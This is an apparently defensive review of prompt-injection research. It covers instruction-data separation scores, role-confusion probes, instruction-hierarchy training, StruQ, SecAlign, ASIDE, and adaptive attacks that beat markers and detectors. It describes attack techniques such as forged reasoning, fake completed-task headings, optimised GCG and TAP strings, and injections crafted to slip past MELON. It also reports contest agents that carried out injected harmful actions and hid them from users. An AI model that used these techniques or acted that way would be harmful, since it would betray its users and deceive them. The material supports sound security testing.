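| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B after reinforcement learning | Fixed markers and authorisation rule | 95.0% | 37.5% | Authorised tasks unchanged at 100% |
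| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B after skill learning | Fixed markers and authorisation rule | 97.5% | 47.5% | Authorised tasks unchanged at 100% |

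## Why a model can ignore a marker, and what training changes

A model processes a boundary marker as ordinary text. The marker shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, and the size of the shift depends on what the model learned from similar text in training.

An ordinary model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers from a fixed table. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs. The embedding therefore doesn't record where the token came from. The word "forward" starts out the same in the owner's request and in a stranger's email, and the model has to infer from the surrounding text whether to act on it.

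### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model makes this distinction. They treat a model *g* as having one input for instructions and another for data. Each test has a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short extra instruction. The model runs once with the probe among the instructions and once with it in the data:

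separation = average difference between *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) and *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*)

A model that simply joins its two inputs behaves the same way both times, so its separation is zero. If a model never follows instructions in its data, its outputs differ and its separation is high.

A model can produce far too many different texts for anyone to calculate this difference directly, so the researchers look for a telltale word. In one test, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. Counting these words gives two scores:

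separation score = probes answered only when they are instructions ÷ probes answered when they are instructions

utility score = probes answered when they are instructions ÷ all probes

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are instructions, and also answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its utility is 80 per cent, and its separation is 25 per cent because it leaves 20 of those 80 unanswered when they are in the data.

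Zverev and colleagues ran 9,160 of these tests on nine models, with the task in the system role and the data in the user role.

| Models and treatment | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models, untreated | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| The same models, best prompt template for each | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| The same models, with a computer-optimised string added | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| The same models, fine-tuned | 95.5% | 50.0% |
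| GPT-4, untreated | 20.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4, best prompt template | 95.3% | 96.6% |

GPT-4's template used separate tags to mark the boundary between the task and the data, and warned the model never to follow instructions in the data. The template helped GPT-4 greatly, but the model still answered hundreds of probes in the data. Gemma-7B stayed at 56.9 per cent even with the template that suited it best.

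Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, produced high separation but reduced utility. Llama-2's separation score reached 93.3 per cent, but its utility fell from 83.3 to 16.5 per cent, so it answered only about one probe in six even when the probe was a proper instruction. The separation score excludes the probes it did not answer, so a developer who saw only that score might choose a model that had largely stopped following instructions.

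These results are for old models. Zverev and colleagues also note that GPT-4 helped write the test data, which may have given it an advantage, and that the user role is a poor stand-in for data because developers train chat models to do what the user says. The probes are harmless questions, so the scores measure a tendency that attackers exploit rather than attack success rates.

### Style and tags

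A model that answers a probe in its data may have registered that the text was data and followed it anyway, or it may never have registered the source. Outputs alone can't separate these explanations. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the model's internal values instead:

1. They took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in the tags for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning.
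2. They recorded the model's internal values for each token and trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to identify the role from them. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.
3. They applied the probe to real conversations with the correct tags, with no tags and with the wrong ones.

For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness".

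Changing the tags had little effect on these numbers, which suggests that tags don't determine how a model represents text. With the correct tags, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning in a conversation about gardening had an 85 per cent probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83 per cent with no tags and 85 per cent inside tags that attributed the text to the user. The researchers then put the users' words from 200 real conversations in tool tags, as if a tool had returned them. Across four open-weight models, Userness stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, and Toolness never exceeded 20 per cent.

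They also tested whether these numbers predict an attack's success. They hid one fixed command, to upload a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and introduced it in 212 different ways. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest. The top 5 per cent for Userness were all introductions that simply stated that the text came from the user.

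Attackers can also imitate the model's own reasoning. In a similar test on several models, a plain injected command succeeded 26 per cent of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2 per cent on the others. Adding forged reasoning that justified the command raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent. In a separate jailbreaking test, forged reasoning succeeded 61 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent after another model rewrote the same argument in a different style. Imitating the wording worked without any reasoning tags, so a wrapper that strips such tags from incoming text wouldn't stop this attack.

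The results of Ye and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that role boundaries do not exist in the model's internal representation. The probe could learn to recognise the tags from neutral web text, so the tags do affect that representation, and tool tags lowered Userness in one model from 99.7 to 87.6 per cent. The evidence that Userness causes attacks to succeed is also incomplete, because an introduction that makes a command sound more like the user may make it more persuasive in other ways. Userness still predicted success among introductions that were all presented as coming from the user. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may differ.

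The findings suggest why a marker can help and still fail. If a plain statement that text comes from the user can raise its Userness, a developer's statement that it comes from outside may lower it. But a stranger can also write a statement about the source and put it right beside the command. Delimiters leave the stranger's sentences sounding just like a user's, whereas datamarking alters every phrase, which may be why datamarking did better in the tests by Hines and colleagues. A developer with an open-weight model could test this guess by measuring the Userness of an injected request with and without each kind of mark.

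The further into the prompt a token was, the less the model represented it as system text, and inserting system tags late in the prompt did not change this. A rule about markers may therefore carry less authority than its system role implies if it comes at the end of a long system prompt.

### Training a ranking of roles

If a model's response to a marker depends on training, developers can try to train the response they want. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output, and generated two kinds of training example.

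OpenAI trained the model on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, it split a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, spread the parts over different roles, and trained the model to write the poem. For conflicting ones, it trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. To produce the web browsing examples, OpenAI used a second model, which it rewarded for writing instructions that disrupted the first model's answers when placed in search results. The correct answer in these examples was what the first model would have written without the injection.

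The researchers generated some of the training data by having a model perform tasks such as summarising, with a system message containing a warning not to follow instructions in the text, much like the warning in a wrapper. They discarded the cases in which the injection still worked, removed the warning from the rest, and trained on those. The model thus learned to behave as if the warning were always there.

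Training improved resistance on every main test, by up to 63 per cent on attempts to extract the system prompt. It also improved resistance to injections in the output of tools other than the browser, although the training data contained no such injections. Describing the hierarchy in a system message worked much less well than training the model to follow it, though combining the two sometimes worked best. The trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests where the requests were designed to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

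In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) later tested an attack on GPT-4o mini, which reportedly used the instruction hierarchy. They put the real task in the user role and the text containing the attack in the output of a dummy tool. The attack, a stock override phrase, succeeded 1 per cent of the time. They couldn't run stronger attacks that require access to a model's internals.

OpenAI has continued this training on newer models. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning. In each exercise, a higher-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as answering only "yes" or "no", and a lower-ranking one tries to get the model to break it. A short program checks the result, so the training doesn't rely on another model's judgement. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, and the model reached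 the ceiling of an internal prompt injection test with fixed attacks. OpenAI reports no loss of capability, but its figures show that the model's win rate in chat comparisons with the older o1 model fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

The 2024 version also treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. This suits an agent that only summarises, but not one whose user asks it to do what a Slack post says. The Qwen model that Wang and colleagues tested could distinguish these cases before it learned from users' approval, so training doesn't have to impose a blanket rule.

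### Reserved tokens in StruQ and SecAlign

A ranking of roles depends on tokens that outsiders can't forge. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combined such tokens with training. Its program first deletes the written forms of these reserved tokens from the outside text, repeating the deletion until none are left. It then puts the developer's instruction and the remaining outside text into a template with the reserved tokens as headings.

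The researchers then trained two base models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on a public collection of instructions, data and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added the instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also inserted an invented answer and imitation headings before the added instruction, to make the first task look finished. They did not modify examples that had no data. In every example, the correct answer responded only to the original instruction.

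The test attacks instructed the model to output a particular word. They included two automated methods, TAP and GCG, that revise an injection many times for each task. TAP uses a second model to propose new wordings. GCG uses the target model's internal gradients to find a string of apparently meaningless characters, so the attacker needs a copy of the model.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
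|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock "ignore" phrase | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| False answer with the real headings | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The stock phrase was a weak attack even against undefended models, which makes GPT-4o mini's 1 per cent less impressive. StruQ stopped nearly all the handwritten attacks, including those with headings that differed slightly from the real ones, with little or no loss of quality in ordinary answers. The automated attacks still often succeeded. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training examples were too generic, because TAP often tied its injection to the user's task.

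SecAlign uses similar data but also trains the model on wrong answers. Each training example has three parts: a prompt with an injection, a good answer to the real instruction, and a bad answer that follows the injection. The injected instruction comes from another example in the collection, so its existing answer can serve as the bad one, and nobody has to write or rate answers. Nine out of ten injections are plain extra instructions, and the rest imitate a completed task.

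StruQ's training only raises the probability of the good answer. A model has so many possible outputs that this may do little to lower the probability of the bad one. SecAlign therefore uses direct preference optimisation, a method for training a model to prefer one answer to another:

loss = −log σ(β log(*p*good ÷ *q*good) − β log(*p*bad ÷ *q*bad))

*p* is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and *q* is the probability it gave that answer before this training. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the comparison. Training reduces the loss by increasing *p*/*q* for the good answer relative to *p*/*q* for the bad answer.

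In tests on two models that already followed instructions, the strongest automated attack gave these success rates:

| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

None of the handwritten attacks succeeded against SecAlign, and the quality of ordinary answers did not fall. But these results come from single requests to small, old models. An attack counted as successful only if the reply began with the chosen word, so a model that did the user's task first and then the attacker's would have passed. Chen and colleagues have since used an improved version of SecAlign to train a 70-billion-parameter open model. The 2025 paper *May I have your Attention?* describes attacks designed to break fine-tuned defences such as these two.

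### Changing how the model represents data

StruQ and SecAlign still give a word the same embedding in an instruction and in an email, whereas ASIDE gives it a different embedding in each. The program labels each token as instruction or data according to its source, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in the embedding in pairs and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The rotation is fixed and adds no trainable parameters, but the model needs further training to use it.

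Zverev and colleagues trained six models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions with data and answers, none of which contained an attack. They compared ASIDE with the same models trained on the same examples with special tokens around the instructions and data and a prompt explaining them. That comparison is useful here because the alternative is a trained boundary marker. ASIDE raised the separation score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, and lowered the average attack success rate on all four tests of indirect injection:

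| Test | Special tokens and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks, familiar kind of data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, unfamiliar kind of data | 45% | 36% |

The results behind the averages are uneven. On StruQ attacks with a familiar kind of data, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate fell from 47.0 to 8.1 per cent with ASIDE, but the rate without ASIDE varied so much between three training runs that the size of the reduction is uncertain. On attacks with an unfamiliar kind of data, Llama 2 7B's rate rose from 45.3 to 50.2 per cent with ASIDE.

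The rotation seems to cause the improvement. Giving injected words their normal embeddings again, with nothing else changed, made the model follow the injections almost twice as often. A simple classifier could also perfectly distinguish instructions from data using the model's first layer. But if the model represents the source this clearly, role confusion can't fully explain the attacks that still worked. A model also has to learn to act on the distinction, and nothing in ASIDE's training data specifically taught it to reject injected instructions.

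The method's developers reported all of these figures, which are for single requests. An agent's conversation is harder to label, because an email that is data in one step may contain a task that the user authorises in the next.

### What code can guarantee and what training can't

These methods combine claims of very different strength, which a developer should keep apart when reading about a new one.

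| Claim | What supports it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text can't contain the reserved token | Ordinary code in the filter or tokenizer | Run every written form of the token through the code and inspect the token numbers |
| The model usually discounts instructions in the text that follows the token | Training | Measure the attack success rate |
| The model never acts on instructions in that text | No available method | – |

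With StruQ, a filter keeps the reserved tokens out of the attacker's text, yet 58 per cent of GCG attacks on Llama still succeeded because the model followed instructions in text that the template had correctly labelled as data.

Even SecAlign's rates of zero come from only 208 texts for each attack, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.4 per cent.

### Choosing a role on a hosted model

A developer who uses a model through a provider's interface can't add reserved tokens, rotate embeddings or repeat the training. But they can choose the role assigned to each piece of text, which lets them use the provider's existing training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes correct labelling as a security requirement, because text with a privileged label has more influence on the model. Ordinary training conversations strengthen this effect, because in most of them the assistant does what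 the system and user messages ask.

Wallace and colleagues advised developers in 2024 not to paste outside text into the same message as the task. They suggested putting the task in the system message and the text in the user message. On models with a trained tool role, that role is a better place for the text, because OpenAI now ranks tool output below everything else. For an agent on a messaging channel, this means several changes to the gateway:

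- Keep the owner's own request in the user role, and move forwarded messages, attachments and quoted posts into tool results.
- Deliver messages from people who have no authority over the agent as the output of a message-reading tool. The dummy tool in the GPT-4o mini test worked this way. The provider's interface may require a matching tool call, which the gateway then has to add.
- Keep channel topics, contact names and file names out of the system prompt.
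- Leave the boundary marker inside the tool result. The role ranks the text, but doesn't tell the model whether it came from the owner's calendar or a stranger.

The forged user messages in the tests by Edelman and colleagues showed that the role alone is not enough. A developer should compare the user role with the tool role when testing the marker and its warning. Some of the injected requests should imitate the owner's style and claim to come from the owner, because role confusion makes these the most dangerous. The tests should also include authorised tasks, especially in the tool role, because a model trained to ignore tool output may refuse them. The developer has to repeat the comparison whenever the provider updates the model.

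## Testing detectors and markers against attackers who adapt

Most of the tests described so far used fixed attacks written in advance, but an attacker whose first message fails can write another. The results for Meta SecAlign, the 70-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained to resist injections, show how much difference this makes. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against it 5 per cent of the time. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) replayed attacks that people had written against other models, and 32 per cent succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used a program that could revise its injection up to 800 times per task, and it found a successful injection for 96 per cent of the tasks.

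A fixed test set can overstate a defence's strength. Developers often tune a defence on published attacks, so a good score may only show that it recognises those attacks and close variants. The attacks may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the revising program found a working injection in 75 per cent of tasks. Finally, a fixed set measures the average success of its attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works and can reuse it.

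### Knowledge, tries and feedback

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker, so the tester has to specify:

- **Knowledge:** whether the attacker knows how the defence works, and whether they can read the model's internal values or only its output.
- **Tries:** how many attempts the attacker gets at each scenario.
- **Feedback:** what a failed attempt reveals, such as the agent's reply, its tool calls or the detector's score.

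Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, assumed the most knowledgeable attacker. They mainly used GCG, the automated method that Chen and colleagues ran against StruQ, and adapted it to find strings that also get past a detector. GCG needs a copy of the model, so they tested two small open models, Vicuna-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

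Nasr and colleagues tested markers and detectors with a program that had access only to outputs. It proposed several injections, tried them on the agent, scored the results, kept the most promising and had a language model revise them. Pass-or-fail results give little guidance while every attempt is failing, so a second model graded how close the attempts came to succeeding. GCG follows the same loop but replaces individual tokens, and some other methods also train the model that writes the attacks. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know which defence it had, if any.

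LLMail-Inject, a public contest organised mainly by Microsoft researchers, comes closest to testing an agent on a messaging channel. A simulated user asked an assistant about their email, and each submission was one email that the assistant might read. Participants tried to get the assistant to send a message to an outside address. In one of the four scenarios, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. They knew which kind of defence they were facing and learned which stages each email had passed, but they couldn't see the assistant's replies.

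A stranger who emails someone's agent may get no feedback. But OpenClaw's code is public, so the stranger can install a copy with the same wrapper and a model the owner is likely to use, then try thousands of injections before sending one. The copy lacks the owner's messages and settings, so results may not carry over to the real agent, but failed attempts on the copy never appear in the owner's log.

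### Markers

Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. They used 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo's simulated Slack, travel and office workspaces. The last column of the table includes only the cases in which the search succeeded.

| Model | Defence | Standard attack | Search, up to 800 tries | Median tries to success |
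|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 17 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

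Spotlighting barely delayed the search on Gemini and Llama. On GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate fell from 75 to 47 per cent with spotlighting, with margins of error of about 10 and 11 percentage points for 80 cases. This doesn't fit the conclusion of Nasr and colleagues that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. The search varies a lot from run to run, and they expect that a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini. Still, a marker may slow an attacker down on a model that is hard to attack.

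They describe spotlighting as delimiters with an instruction about the delimited text, the form that Hines and colleagues advise against. The result is therefore weak evidence about datamarking. It also shows that a marker can reduce a model's performance on ordinary tasks, since Llama completed 39 per cent of them with spotlighting and 57 per cent without.

In one Slack scenario in their contest, a higher share of submissions succeeded with spotlighting than without it on four of six models. The share rose from 29 to 44 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 11 to 3 per cent on Grok 4. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers, because participants chose which challenges to attempt and how often, so the two groups of submissions differed in the attackers' skill and effort as well as in the defence. An open contest can show that people get past a marker, as they did 265 times here,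 but it is a poor way to measure the marker's effect.

Zhan and colleagues put delimiters around tool output on Vicuna-7B, and their optimised strings still succeeded more than half the time, as they did against all eight defences in the study. They point out that these rates exceed those of the original attacks on an undefended agent, which were 56 per cent for Vicuna and 9 per cent for Llama. That comparison shows that optimisation makes an attack much stronger. Because it changes both the attack and the defence, it does not show how much protection the defence still gave against the stronger attack.

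### Detectors

Nasr and colleagues ran the same search against four detectors and gave it each detector's verdict and confidence score. Two of the agents gave these results:

| Detector | Search success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search success, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks done, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks done, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| ProtectAI | 90% | 81% | 39% | 42% |
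| Prompt Guard | 94% | 75% | 72% | 77% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% | 54% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 90% | 56% | 59% | 61% |

PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a detector. This fits the high false positive rate Liu measured for PIGuard on tool outputs. Prompt Guard barely reduced task completion but stopped very few attacks. The ProtectAI rates exclude some attacks that its false alarms made impossible, so its 81 per cent can't be compared directly with the 75 per cent measured without a detector.

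Many of the successful injections contained no hostile wording. One type presented the harmful action as a routine step that company policy required before the user's task could go ahead. A detector that flagged such text would also flag a lot of genuine office mail.

Anyone can download ProtectAI, Prompt Guard or PIGuard and score an injection before sending it, so an attacker can learn these detectors' scores even if a gateway drops messages without explanation. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, the ProtectAI classifier flagged 61 per cent of the original attacks. After the attacks were optimised against the classifier, it flagged 1 per cent of those on Vicuna and 10 per cent of those on Llama. A filter that looks for garbled text caught 65 per cent of ordinary optimised strings, but only about 1 per cent of strings optimised to read naturally.

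Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker even when the defence gives them no score. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. It raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls in both runs, because those calls must have come from the untrusted text. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without a description of MELON. With a description, the search produced injections that included an instruction to ignore them if the agent was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

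### An email assistant with several defences

LLMail-Inject tested stronger detectors than these and tested defences in combination. Its more thorough version of spotlighting combined random delimiters with datamarking. TaskTracker, one of the detectors, compares a model's internal values before and after the model reads an email to see whether its task has changed. The table gives the share of teams that eventually beat each defence in the profit-forecast scenario, with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. The number of tries is averaged over all four scenarios.

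| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average tries before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All of these together | 16.6% | – |

Nearly a third of teams got past the judge because they could keep trying, although it did very well on a fixed set of emails. When the researchers later replayed more than 25,000 emails that had triggered the tool in the first phase, the judge detected 99.4 per cent of them, with no false alarms on the harmless emails they had invented. Teams also varied widely around the averages in the last column. For the text classifier, the average was 89 tries but the standard deviation was 426, so a few teams needed very many tries and most probably needed far fewer than 89.

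The contest had no undefended assistant for comparison, since each of the 40 challenges in the first phase combined one of four scenarios, one of two models and one of five defence settings. Spotlighting appeared to stop nearly every attack on the smaller model, Phi-3, when the prompt contained many emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't process the marked text properly, in which case it would have failed at ordinary requests too.

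Combining the defences helped, but 16.6 per cent of teams still beat the full combination, whereas multiplying the four separate failure rates gives about 4 per cent. Teams that can get past one defence are more likely to get past the next, and those that attempted the full combination were probably better than average. A developer therefore can't estimate the combined strength of a marker and a detector by multiplying their failure rates.

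An attack worded mildly enough to pass as ordinary mail is less likely to influence the model, which is one reason to combine defences. In the first phase, 19 per cent of the emails that a detector flagged had triggered the tool, compared with 4 per cent of those that escaped detection.

For the second phase, the researchers updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge, added instructions to the system prompt, removed fake control tokens and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. None of the 90,916 new submissions beat the full combination on GPT-4o mini, the best result for lightweight defences in any of these studies. However, the test lasted five weeks and covered one kind of harmful action, and the researchers changed so many things at once that it's impossible to tell which changes mattered. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks also get past combined detectors, but their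 published rates are for one defence at a time, and Zhan and colleagues didn't test combinations.

### Why published success rates differ so much

OpenClaw's page on prompt injection cites two findings that seem hard to reconcile. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time in the 272,000-attack contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. But adaptive attackers have beaten state-of-the-art defences more than 80 per cent of the time, and Nasr and colleagues report similar results.

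Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, while Nasr and colleagues give the share of cases in which at least one of up to 800 attempts worked. The contest's published rates cover 37 of its 41 scenarios, leaving out four from a preliminary round. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. The success rate against Claude was therefore 0.5 per cent when counted by attempt and 35 per cent when counted by scenario.

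The contest's scoring rule lowers its rates further, because most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user. A program checked the tool calls for the action, and a language model graded the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 hid only about 24 per cent of the harmful actions it took, so it must have carried them out in about 2 per cent of attempts, four times its published rate. Users are better off knowing that an agent has emailed their invoices to a stranger, but telling them doesn't undo the harm.

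The success rate also depends on the quality of the attacks, and the 0.5 per cent figure includes clumsy attempts by beginners. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model in the contest, 2.5 per cent succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. In a set of attacks that the security company Gray Swan rates as very strong, 4.7 per cent succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

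The setting also affects how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests), reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

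#### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Several system cards report success rates for both one attempt and many, so readers can check the formula against them. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which come from another Gray Swan benchmark.

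| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The reported rates are all lower, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that 1 per cent of attempts succeed in half of an agent's scenarios and none succeed in the other half. The average success rate is 0.5 per cent, but after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has succeeded in only about 32 per cent of them, and further attempts can never raise that figure above 50 per cent.

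Learning has the opposite effect. A contestant in the study by Dziemian and colleagues found a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and successes against two of the models rose sharply once such templates were in use. In the rerun, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. An attacker who already has such an attack starts with a success rate above 0.5 per cent. The formula therefore gives a rough estimate for a persistent attacker who learns nothing, but it can be too high or too low for a real one.

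#### Newer models

The most recent models do much better on these tests. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

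TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05 per cent of direct injections and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect injections are the main concern for an agent that reads other people's messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the indirect rate has since fallen to 0.21 per cent. These rates are averages per attempt. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Astra may do less well against attackers who work differently. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly.

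Automated attackers have improved too. Nasr and colleagues gave the same 29 scenarios to people and to their search program. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the contest by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people. The comparison may favour GPT-Red, because OpenAI was reporting on its own tool and the contestants had many other models to attack. Still, human testers alone may no longer be enough to find the worst case.

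Some of the improvement in models should carry over to attacks not designed for them. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new injections based on the techniques that worked in their contest, without revising any that failed. Of these, 18 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2 per cent against GPT-5.2. When they replayed the contest's own emails, 58 per cent succeeded against GPT-4o and 23 per cent against GPT-5. An owner who runs an agent on a small or old model shouldn't rely on the figures for Opus 5 or Astra.

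### Testing one's own agent

Developers can't tell from published rates how a particular agent will perform with its own tools, channels and wrapper. To find out, they can test a separate copy of the agent, connected to test accounts that contain invented data.

Start by writing about 20 scenarios. Each needs an ordinary request from the user, a place where an outsider could put text, and a harmful action that a program can verify, such as an email in the outbox. Include some requests that authorise the agent to do what a message asks. Confirm that the agent can carry out each harmful action when the user asks for it directly, or a failed attack will prove nothing. Then test the agent in this order:

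1. **Baseline.** Switch off the marker and the detector. Run a fixed set of attacks, then let an automated search or a person revise the failures, with the same number of tries for each scenario.
2. **Marker only.** Repeat both parts. Begin the revisions afresh, since attacks tuned to the baseline would make the marker look better than it is.
3. **Detector only.** Repeat again, and let flagged messages continue to the agent in the test copy. The log will then show which alarms would have prevented a harmful action and which attacks would have failed anyway.
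4. **Marker and detector together.** Run the detector on the original text, before the marker changes it, as the live agent would.
5. **Human attempts on the combination.** Give two or more people a fixed number of tries. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling them about every defence. The testers should also see the wrapper's code, the agent's replies and the detector's verdicts.

Steps 1 to 4 should also include runs of the ordinary requests without any attack, to record how many the agent completes and how many the detector interrupts.

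Teams in LLMail-Inject took 89 tries on average to beat the text classifier and 506 to beat the judge, so a human tester who made only 20 tries per scenario would learn little. But at two minutes a try, 200 tries at each of 20 scenarios would take about 133 hours. A developer with less time could test only the five scenarios where a successful attack would do the most damage, which would take about 33 hours.

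For each condition, evaluators should report the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, and the number of attempts before the first success. They should count every harmful action as a success and note separately whether the agent told the user about it. They should also check surprising results by hand, because automatic scoring can be wrong. Nasr and colleagues needed human judges to settle some disputed attempts in their contest, and in another test their attacking program learned to raise its score without achieving the real goal.

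Even a perfect result from a small test is weak evidence. If the testers fail in all five scenarios, the upper limit on the share of similar scenarios they could beat is still 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The developer can report that two people who knew the defence failed in 200 tries at each of five scenarios, which gives readers more information than an attack success rate of zero.

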